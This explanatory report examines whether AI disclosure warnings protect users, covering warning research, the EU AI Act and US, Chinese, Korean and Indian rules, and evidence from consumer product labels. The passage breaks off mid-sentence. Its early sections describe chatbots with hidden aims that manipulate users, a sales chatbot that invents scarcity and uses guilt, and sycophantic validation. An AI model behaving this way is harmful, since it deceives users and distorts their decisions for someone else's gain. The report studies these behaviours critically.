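# Do disclosure warnings protect users from manipulative or biased AI outputs?

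## What is a disclosure warning, and what would count as protection?

A disclosure warning is any notice meant to help a user judge an AI system or its output. Examples include the small print under a chat box about possible mistakes, a badge on a computer-generated video, and a notice that a shop pays for a chatbot's recommendations. Companies post some of these notices voluntarily, and laws now require others. They cost little and don't change the AI system itself, so whether they protect anyone depends on who reads them and what those readers do next.

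Research on consumer products uses the word "warning" more narrowly. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter of a US Food and Drug Administration guide, treats warnings as disclosures that alert people to a risk. That distinction is hard to apply to AI. An "AI generated" badge names no danger but is partly meant to make people cautious, so the broader sense of "warning", which includes such labels, is more useful.

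### Persuasion, manipulation and bias

Persuasion is the widest of the three ideas. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Much of it is harmless. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and the chatbot argues for the heat pump, giving running costs, noise levels and the size of the grant, all of which the person can check. This is rational persuasion, because the chatbot's aim is open and its arguments work only if they hold up when the person examines them.

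Manipulation, on the same account, is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting the facts. Suppose an installer sets up its own chatbot to sell the most expensive model. The chatbot falsely tells the same customer that only two units are left at this price, and adds that a caring parent would not wait another winter. Customers may well not notice the manipulation, which is much of the case for telling them about it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people discussed imaginary purchases and personal conflicts with chatbots that had hidden aims, and at least three-quarters of the people in each group rated the chatbot helpful.

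Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Two popular tests are whether the influence is hidden and whether it bypasses reason, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) criticizes both. People often believe a credible witness without conscious reasoning, for example, and nobody calls that manipulation. The dispute affects how much a warning can protect users. If manipulation has to be hidden, a warning that exposes it also ends it, at least for users who take the warning in. But if manipulation can work through guilt or false urgency, users may know exactly what is happening and still feel pressured.

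Bias is a systematic lean in an AI system's output towards some view, product or person, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a man might describe a quarrel with his sister and ask a chatbot who was in the wrong. The chatbot tells him his behaviour was understandable, but it would have told his sister the same about hers if she had asked first. This bias is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong. Nobody set out to change the man's mind, but he may come away surer of himself and less inclined to ring her. Bias and manipulation can overlap, since a company can also build in a lean on purpose.

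### Six types of notice

Disclosure warnings differ in what they reveal. The sample wordings below for identity, error and bias come from an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Those for content and intent come from an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The sponsorship wording is invented.

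| Type | What the user learns | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI-identity disclosure | The user is dealing with an AI and not a person | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| AI-content label | AI made or altered this text, image, audio clip or video | "AI generated" |
| Error warning | The system can give wrong answers | "This chatbot is AI, and may make mistakes." |
| Bias warning | The system leans towards a view or tends to agree with the user | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
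| Sponsorship disclosure | Someone pays for, or profits from, the recommendation | "Sponsored: we earn a commission if you buy this." |
| Intent disclosure | What the AI has been instructed to make the user think or do, and by what method | "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." |

The last wording is only the start of a longer card, which also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and the method it would use.

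These warnings contain less information than the label on a bottle of drain cleaner. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and directions for avoiding the hazard. An AI-identity disclosure has none of these. The error and bias warnings in the table name a hazard but leave out what the user should do about it.

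### From notice to action

In *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Wogalter and colleagues describe a warning as working in stages. A source sends a message through a channel, and the person receiving it must then attend to it, understand it, reconcile it with their existing beliefs and attitudes, become motivated to comply, and change their behavior. The process can stop at any stage.

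For AI notices the chain needs one more link. Its steps are then these:

1. The notice appears, at a moment when it can still make a difference.
2. The user notices it. This gets harder with repetition, because attention to a warning declines as people see it again and again (habituation).
3. The user understands it. Andrews reports that people tend to grasp specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor".
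4. The user believes it, and believes that it applies to them. People readily grant that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects themselves.
5. The user corrects their own judgement by the right amount.
6. The user acts on the corrected judgement.

A disclosure warning requires users to correct their own judgment, which most product warnings do not. "Do not mix with bleach" is an instruction that people either follow or don't. Someone who learns that a chatbot favours one product has to work out how far that bias has already moved their opinion, then move it back by the same amount. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), a person must be willing and able to look for a bias, find its source, have some theory of its direction and size, and be willing and able to apply that theory. A typical AI notice helps with only part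 of this. "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and "May make mistakes" gives neither.

Some invented numbers show how a warning can have little effect even when most users believe it. Suppose 1,000 people ask the chatbot in a banking app to help them choose a savings account. Without any sales talk, they would all score account A at 60 out of 100 and account B at 40. But the app's owner earns a commission on B, and the chatbot's sales talk raises B's score to 70, so without a warning all 1,000 would open B. Now suppose a sponsorship disclosure appears on every screen, and 950 people notice it, 900 understand it and 800 believe it. Of those 800, 700 undercorrect, taking only 6 points off B's score although the sales talk added 30. B still scores 64, so they open it. The other 100 take off the full 30 points and prefer A, but 80 of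 them still open B because the chatbot shows a button for it, while A requires filling in a form somewhere else. A survey would find that 95% of users noticed the disclosure and 80% believed it, but it changed the choices of only 20 people in 1,000.

People can also correct too much. A 1994 review by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, quoted by Econlib (2010), found that alerting people to a possible bias led to full correction in some studies and to undercorrection, overcorrection or no correction in others. Petty and colleagues got people to correct for a bias that was not there. Their subjects' feelings about a speaker had not swayed them, but when told to disregard those feelings, they were more persuaded by a dislikable speaker than by a likable one. Similarly, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024)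 found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims, but also lowered belief in true ones in the United States and Poland.

For example, suppose a chatbot makes ten recommendations, eight sound and two slanted towards a sponsor. If following sound advice and rejecting slanted advice both count as good decisions, a trusting user who follows all ten decides well eight times. A warning makes a second user wary of everything, so they follow only half of each kind, four sound and one slanted, and decide well five times. The warning has backfired, because it has left this user worse off than no warning would have. This wary user lacks discernment, the ability to trust sound content more than unsound content. A warning that led a user to follow seven of the sound recommendations and neither of the slanted ones would count as protection,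 because that user would decide well nine times.

### What experiments measure

Researchers usually measure one or more of four things: whether people recall the notice, whether they trust the AI system, whether their attitudes change, and what they choose.

Remembering a warning shows at most that a person noticed it, and even that memory can be wrong. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of the people who were shown no AI label remembered seeing one.

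A drop in trust doesn't show that a warning protects users, because the harm comes from relying on bad advice, and trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust from reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI help. They describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person can distrust a system and still rely on it to save time or effort. When reliance does fall along with trust, it may fall for good and bad advice alike, as with the wary user above. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a label may offer "a false sense of protection" if it changes people's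 view of an AI system without reducing its influence.

Attitude change is a more relevant measure. Researchers ask people for their opinion, say on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The shift that the conversation causes is its persuasive effect. If the effect is smaller among people who saw a warning, the warning has reduced the chatbot's influence. That doesn't necessarily mean it has protected them, because people may be worse off if they resist a sound argument based on accurate facts.

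The best evidence of whether a warning works is what people do. Wogalter and colleagues hold that researchers should ideally test every warning by its effect on behaviour in real settings, but they concede that cost and risk often prevent this. It would also be unethical to let volunteers lose their savings to test a label. Experimenters therefore use substitutes such as small sums of money, imaginary purchases and stated intentions, each of which leaves some doubt about how people would behave with more at stake.

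Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harm in the outcome of manipulation and the harm in the process, meaning the disrespect of influencing someone without their knowledge. A person who thinks users have a right to know what they are dealing with can reasonably support disclosure even if it changes no decisions. But this argument is about what companies owe their users, and it gives no reason to expect that disclosure will make users safer.

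### Reading the numbers

Comparing people who noticed a warning with people who didn't would be misleading, because careful people may be both more likely to read labels and harder to fool. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the warning. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so if a later difference between them is too large to be due to chance, the warning caused it.

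Many of the better experiments are also preregistered. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features of this practice: researchers fix their design and analysis in advance, post the plan publicly before they see any outcomes, and report every planned analysis. Otherwise, a team that measured ten outcomes could report only the one that happened to change.

Studies report results in different units. If 60% of unwarned users and 45% of warned users pick the sponsored product, the difference is 15 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%. Attitudes are usually measured in points on a scale. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation), which gives the effect size d. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, planned for a spread of 24.5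 points, so a difference of 3.7 points gave a d of about 0.15. A d of 0.2 is small by convention. It means that, if the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Every such figure is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well; if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval includes zero, the result is called "not significant". Suppose a warning seems to cut sponsored purchases by 4 percentage points, with an interval running from a cut of 12 to a rise of 4. The experiment hasn't shown that the warning works, but it hasn't shown that it fails either, because a worthwhile cut of 12 points also fits the data. Lakens (2017) complains in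 *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often infer from a non-significant result that there is no effect.

No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest effect they care about in advance, then test whether the data rule out effects that large, usually by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points either way. Their interval for the effect of an AI-identity disclosure on persuasion ran from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect was smaller than the limit. By contrast, the most explicit label in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had an estimated effect of d = −0.09 on people's belief that they were in the right, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.02. The interval includes zero, so the result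 is not significant, but it also extends past the team's preset limit of 0.15, which leaves a modest benefit possible.

Much then depends on where the limit is set. Back pain has a natural limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives it as 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. An equivalent is harder to identify for a political opinion or a savings account, and a shift too small to matter to one user may still matter when a chatbot talks to millions.

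## What must AI companies tell users today?

Laws require some disclosure warnings, and companies post others by choice. As of December 2026, most of the legal duties are to tell users that they are talking to an AI or looking at something an AI made. Very few require companies to disclose who pays for an AI's advice or what its owner wants the user to do.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The broadest duties come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes, such as an advertising agency that makes a video with an image generator. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use the output,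 unless the companies could not have foreseen that use.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and "manipulation at scale". For chatbots, the specific aims are to help people make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid relying on it too much, and adjust their trust accordingly. In a statement reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, gave a different reason, which is that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. Experiments can show whether notices achieve the aims in the guidelines, but the right to know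 doesn't depend on the results.

**Chatbots and agents.** *Article 50* requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The law prescribes no wording for this AI-identity disclosure, so a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would do, as would a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call. The European Commission's guidelines rule out some options, including a clause buried in the terms and conditions, the bare word "assistant", and a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI".

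One prominent notice is usually enough. The guidelines mention the risk that users will stop noticing warnings they see often ("banner blindness"), and call for notices in proportion to the context. Reminders are likely to be necessary where users are more vulnerable or more easily misled, for example with children, AI companions, and advice about money, health or law. Providers must also make sure that a system identifies itself as an AI whenever someone asks.

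Providers can leave out the notice where the use of AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The guidelines limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt, and exclude systems open to a general public that includes children, older people and others who may find the AI harder to recognise. ChatGPT therefore probably doesn't qualify, even though few of its users mistake it for a human. A coding assistant available only to professional developers does qualify, but a lifelike robotic pet doesn't. The law firm Gleiss Lutz points out that a chatbot that recommends products in an online shop generally doesn't either.

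AI agents, which can book, buy and negotiate for people, have to reveal more. The guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If Ms Novak's agent haggles with a garage over a used car, it should tell the garage that it is an AI and that it works for Ms Novak. This protects the garage, but unlike a sponsorship disclosure, it doesn't tell Ms Novak whether the agent's developer earns a commission from some garages and not others.

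**Machine-readable marks.** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-made. People can't see these marks, so the marks aren't disclosure warnings in themselves. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) describes how Anthropic plans to comply. Future Claude models will write watermarked text that contains no hidden characters and that readers can't tell from unmarked text. This kind of watermarking slightly influences the model's choice of words. Readers benefit only if a platform or detection tool turns the mark into something visible.

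Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this duty (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This grace period did not cover the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, which has applied to chatbots among these systems since August.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use AI to recognise those people's emotions or to categorise them by their faces or other biometric data. The notice must disclose that the system is operating but need not give its purpose, as the Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' moods would have to disclose the mood-reading, but Article 50 would not require it to say that the readings decide which discounts people see. Data-protection law has its own disclosure requirements, which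 may cover the purpose.

Deployers must label deepfakes as AI content. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, "real" includes things that could plausibly exist, so an invented person in a realistic video counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a discreet label that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

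Text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The publisher can omit the label if a human has reviewed the text's substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. The duty doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer to a single user, because that answer isn't published.

The deployer's duties don't apply to private individuals, so someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it. They also don't apply to a platform that only carries other people's content. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels and help users spot AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

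### The EU's code, icons and fines

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that its measures are good enough. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026), up from about 190 at the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the part on machine-readable marks. The code doesn't cover the AI-identity disclosure, and each provider chooses its own method for that.

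Deployers who sign the code agree to use an EU icon or an equivalent label, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The three EU icons are a basic one, one for content that AI generated entirely, and one for human-made content that AI partly modified. The European Commission reports in *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* that the basic icon did better on every measure in user tests when a text label such as "modified" accompanied it. The Commission also warns that displaying an icon doesn't by itself establish compliance.

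Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they are new to it. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Common technical standards for marking are still in preparation, according to the same article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

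### US state laws

In the United States, disclosure duties for chatbots come mainly from the states. An early example is California's bot law, in force since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Whoever runs the bot avoids liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The notice doesn't have to mention the bot's purpose, so a campaign bot that is clearly labeled as a bot complies even if it never names the candidate it promotes.

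Utah's general rule is narrower. A business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose this when a customer clearly asks, and people in licensed occupations must disclose it unprompted in high-risk exchanges. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is stricter and, unusually, requires them to disclose sponsorship. A chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must identify the advertisement as one and disclose any business relationship behind it. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists Maine and New Jersey as other states with broad chatbot laws.

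Most of the recent activity concerns companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. Companies must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is closer to an ordinary product warning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes SB 243 as based on both disclosures and safety protocols,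 such as referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, and Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, 2026). Many of these laws have yet to take effect. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and Nebraska's starts in July 2027. The laws also differ in how often they require reminders. Some states require them every three hours for minors only, while others require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors (map in MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

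How much these laws protect a typical user depends on how they define the systems they cover. Washington's law covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user" and exempts those used only for customer service or productivity, so it would not normally cover a shop's sales chatbot. Penalties also vary, and in Oregon users can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee goes beyond disclosure by prohibiting AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

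### China, South Korea and India

The main Asian rules focus on labelling AI-made content. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label on AI-made content that might confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label its output, with a clearer notice for realistic deepfakes. India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require prominent labels on realistic synthetic images, audio and video.

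China and India also place duties on the platforms that distribute content. Chinese platforms must look for the hidden label and add a visible notice when they find it, and large social media platforms in India must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic. Readers are more likely to learn of a hidden label under these rules than under Article 50, which lets platforms ignore it.

| Rule | Main duty to inform | Type of disclosure |
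|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers tell people they are interacting with an AI | AI-identity disclosure |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers put a machine-readable mark on AI output | None until someone makes the mark visible; then an AI-content label |
| EU, Article 50(3) | Deployers tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is operating | Closest to an AI-identity disclosure |
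| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | AI-content label |
| California, bot law | Bots that sell or seek votes must not hide that they are bots | AI-identity disclosure |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots identify themselves, with reminders for minors | AI-identity disclosure, plus a warning about suitability for minors |
| New York, companion law | Companion chatbots identify themselves, with reminders | AI-identity disclosure |
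| Utah | Businesses disclose AI when asked; mental-health chatbots identify themselves and label advertisements | AI-identity disclosure; sponsorship disclosure for mental-health chatbots |
| Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | Companion chatbots identify themselves | AI-identity disclosure |
| China | Companies label AI content visibly and in metadata | AI-content label |
| South Korea | Companies announce generative AI and label its output | AI-identity disclosure and AI-content label |
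| India | Platforms and AI tools label realistic synthetic media | AI-content label |

### What companies do voluntarily

None of the duties in the table requires an error warning, yet this is probably the notice that chatbot users see most often. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all carried a line near the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes, usually with advice to check its answers. But the same line appears whether the user asks about a recipe or a drug dose, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

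Platforms began labelling AI content before the law required anyone to. TikTok and Meta were doing so by 2024, relying partly on uploaders to declare their use of AI and partly on marks embedded in the files. Romain Digneaux of the software company Proton, whose guide to the Act Uuk summarises, presents the labels on Instagram and TikTok as an effect of the new EU rules. That is only partly right, because the duty to label a deepfake falls on whoever used AI professionally to make it, so a platform that labels a private user's video is doing more than Article 50 requires.

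### What the rules leave out

The EU says it wants people to calibrate their trust in chatbots, but it only requires companies to tell them that the chatbot is an AI. They can't tell from that notice the direction or size of any bias, and someone who thinks computers are neutral might even trust the advice more after reading it.

Of the duties in the table, only Utah's rule on advertising by mental-health chatbots requires a company to reveal who profits from a recommendation. None requires a bias warning, even when a company's own tests have shown that its model flatters users. None requires an intent disclosure either, so a chatbot instructed to change users' minds about a tax or a vaccine can comply by identifying itself as an AI.

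Other EU laws also require some disclosures. Consumer law prohibits misleading omissions, including a trader's failure to make its commercial intent clear, and the regulation on political advertising requires political adverts to name their sponsor. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform must explain the main criteria its recommender system uses to rank content. The European Commission's guidelines treat that duty as separate from Article 50, because recommender systems don't in principle interact with users directly. Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to explain why it recommends a particular product.

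The banking chatbot in the earlier example would have to tell customers in the EU that it is an AI. It could still recommend savings account B without mentioning that the bank earned a commission on it, unless consumer or financial law required the bank to disclose this.

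## Do warnings on consumer products change what people do?

The notices about AI that these laws require are too new for anyone to have studied their long-term effects, but consumer products have carried warnings for decades. In 1966 the United States became the first country to require them on cigarette packs, and researchers have since tested warnings on food, alcohol and computers. These warnings change behaviour, but often only a little, and they work best under conditions that most AI notices don't meet.

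### Attention, understanding, belief and behaviour

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis by Purmehdi and colleagues, averages 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, more than three times as many as any earlier meta-analysis of warning labels. It separates labels meant to make people cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes, from labels about safe use, such as those on drain cleaner.

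The meta-analysis gives each effect as a correlation r, which is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the outcome. The table adds the rough equivalent in d, assuming that half the people saw the label.

| Outcome | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | r = 0.32 (d ≈ 0.68) | r = 0.35 (d ≈ 0.75) |
| Comprehension | r = 0.37 (d ≈ 0.80) | r = 0.29 (d ≈ 0.61) |
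| Recall | r = 0.31 (d ≈ 0.65) | r = 0.32 (d ≈ 0.68) |
| Judgment | r = 0.22 (d ≈ 0.45) | r = 0.21 (d ≈ 0.43) |
| Behaviour | r = 0.18 (d ≈ 0.37) | r = 0.39 (d ≈ 0.85) |

Labels that urge people to stop affect behaviour only about half as much as they affect comprehension, so many people understand the label and carry on. An r of 0.18 is still useful. If half the people in a study complied, about 59% of those who saw the label would have complied, compared with 41% of those who didn't see it.

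Safe-use labels have their largest effect on behaviour, probably because the actions they recommend, such as putting on gloves, are much easier than giving up smoking. The effect on judgment may be smaller because people can follow an instruction without changing their opinion of the product.

These averages probably overstate how much labels change behavior in everyday life. Visual Expert, a website about human error and safety, points out that obeying a warning usually has a drawback, such as having to walk around a lawn instead of across it, or using a weaker bug killer that leaves some ants alive. People in a study don't face these drawbacks, and they are thinking about safety because the experimenter has brought it up, whereas at home they would be thinking about the task, such as getting rid of ants.

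### Cigarette packs

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested cigarette pack warnings in a four-week trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina (*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*). Smokers brought about eight days' worth of cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff put labels on the packs. Half of the smokers, chosen at random, got a warning with a picture of a harm of smoking, which covered the top half of the front and back of the pack. The others got one of the text warnings that US packs have carried on the side since 1985. Because both groups got warnings, the trial can't show how either kind compares with no warning.

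During the four weeks, 40% of the smokers with picture warnings stopped smoking for at least a day because they were trying to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. The odds of trying were 1.29 times as high in the picture group (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

These figures rely on smokers' own reports of quitting, and some smokers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. People who volunteer for a trial like this may also be keener to quit than most smokers. And because the picture labels were bigger and more prominent than the text labels, it's unclear how much of the effect came from the pictures themselves.

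The picture group felt more fear and disgust than the other group, thought more about the harms of smoking, and talked about them more with other people. But both groups rated their own chance of being harmed by smoking the same on average, 3.4 out of 5, so the pictures don't seem to have worked by teaching smokers that cigarettes are dangerous.

An earlier meta-analysis of 37 experiments with 33,613 people, *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015), found much the same. Pictorial warnings attracted more attention than text warnings (d = 0.79) and did more to strengthen people's intention to quit (d = 0.54), but they also annoyed people more. They made no clear difference to how likely people thought harm was (d = 0.02) or how well people remembered the text (d = −0.03). Only one of the experiments measured smoking itself, and in all but one, researchers questioned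 people straight after showing them the warnings.

In the meta-analysis, people who saw both picture and text warnings also rated the pictures as far more motivating than the text (d = 1.37). The difference was much smaller when each person saw only one kind, as a real smoker would (d = 0.51). Asking people to compare AI labels side by side could therefore exaggerate the differences between them.

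A stronger intention to quit doesn't always lead to quitting. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, followed 357 daily smokers in San Diego who weren't ready to quit. For three months the smokers bought cigarettes from the researchers in ordinary US packs, blank packs, or packs with graphic Australian warning pictures. Those with pictures thought about quitting more often than those with ordinary packs, but they smoked about as much and were not clearly more likely to quit. Only 16 people in the whole trial managed a month without smoking, which is far too few to detect a difference of two smokers in every hundred, so the trial doesn't contradict the result from Brewer and colleagues.

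Most AI notices are plain text, so it also matters whether text warnings work better than nothing. *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (2025) reports a three-week trial with 1,029 users of small cigars, who saw picture warnings, the existing US text warnings or no warnings. About 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with about 30% of both the text group and the group that saw no warnings.

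### Calories on menus

A calorie label gives people a number and leaves them to decide what to do about it. In January 2025, Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of these labels, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025). The review pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants and found that labels led people to choose about 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. This is about two almonds, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*.

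The effect is equivalent to a d of 0.06 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.08). The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as high, so we can be fairly confident that the effect is real and very small. They also found a larger reduction, of 35 calories per meal, in studies that measured what people ate, but they have little confidence in that figure because the studies were short and took place in laboratories.

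A diner wouldn't notice a difference of 11 calories, but it could add up over years and across millions of people. Whether that justifies a law depends on the law's drawbacks. The same reasoning could justify a cheap AI notice that helps only a few users, provided it doesn't make the others worse off.

Data from England help explain why the effect is so small. Since April 2022, large restaurants, cafes, pubs and takeaways in England have had to show calories. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, surveyed 6,578 customers as they left these businesses, about half before the law took effect and half after. The share who noticed calorie labels rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, and customers guessed the calories in their meals more accurately. But only 209 of the 3,270 customers in the later survey, about 6%, said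 they had used the labels to decide what to buy.

The survey found no significant change in the calories people bought. The adjusted estimate was a rise of 11 calories, with a 95% interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50. This is compatible with the Cochrane review, because a 1.8% cut in the average purchase of about 1,000 calories would be 18 calories, which is within that interval. The English results also show that a law can make people better informed with little or no visible effect on what they buy.

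### What makes a warning work

The clearest advantage of a vivid warning is that people notice it. Pictures on cigarette packs draw attention, and even a few words can help. According to *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, the US government guide that contains Andrews's chapter, people spot alcohol warnings faster when the labels include the words "Government Warning". IBTimes' *Warning Labels For Unhealthy Food Not So Effective Unless It's 'In-Your-Face'* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses in which warnings shaped like stop signs deterred people most from unhealthy food.

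Seeing the warning at the moment of choice also helps. A smoker holds the pack each time they take out a cigarette, and Brewer and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker could see the warning around 600 times a month. But good timing isn't enough. When Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues tested health warnings on drinks in an online shop, they found no evidence that people chose or bought less alcohol (*Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, 2023).

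A warning is more useful if it names a specific harm and tells people how to avoid it. The pictures in the cigarette trial showed specific harms of smoking, but the researchers had removed the phone number of a quit-smoking helpline because tobacco companies had objected to it in court. Brewer and colleagues didn't test the warnings with the number, but they think it might have made them work even better, since fear fades quickly and people need something they can do about it straight away.

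Whether people heed a warning depends largely on how easy the safer action is. Visual Expert calls this one of the few solid findings in research on warnings, and it fits the larger effect of safe-use labels on behaviour. A warning that a ladder is slippery when wet should work much better if there is a dry ladder next to it than if the nearest dry one is across town.

Purmehdi and colleagues found that labels were more effective when a wider campaign had already introduced people to the message (r = 0.49). People look at a label for a second or two, and a message they recognise takes less time to understand.

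### Getting used to warnings

Even a well-designed warning can become less effective as people get used to it. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after people had seen a computer security warning only twice, and fell further with each repetition.

A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people disobey the warning, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, also measured behaviour. They asked students to download three phone apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran, and rank them, every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. Students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record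 them through the microphone or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

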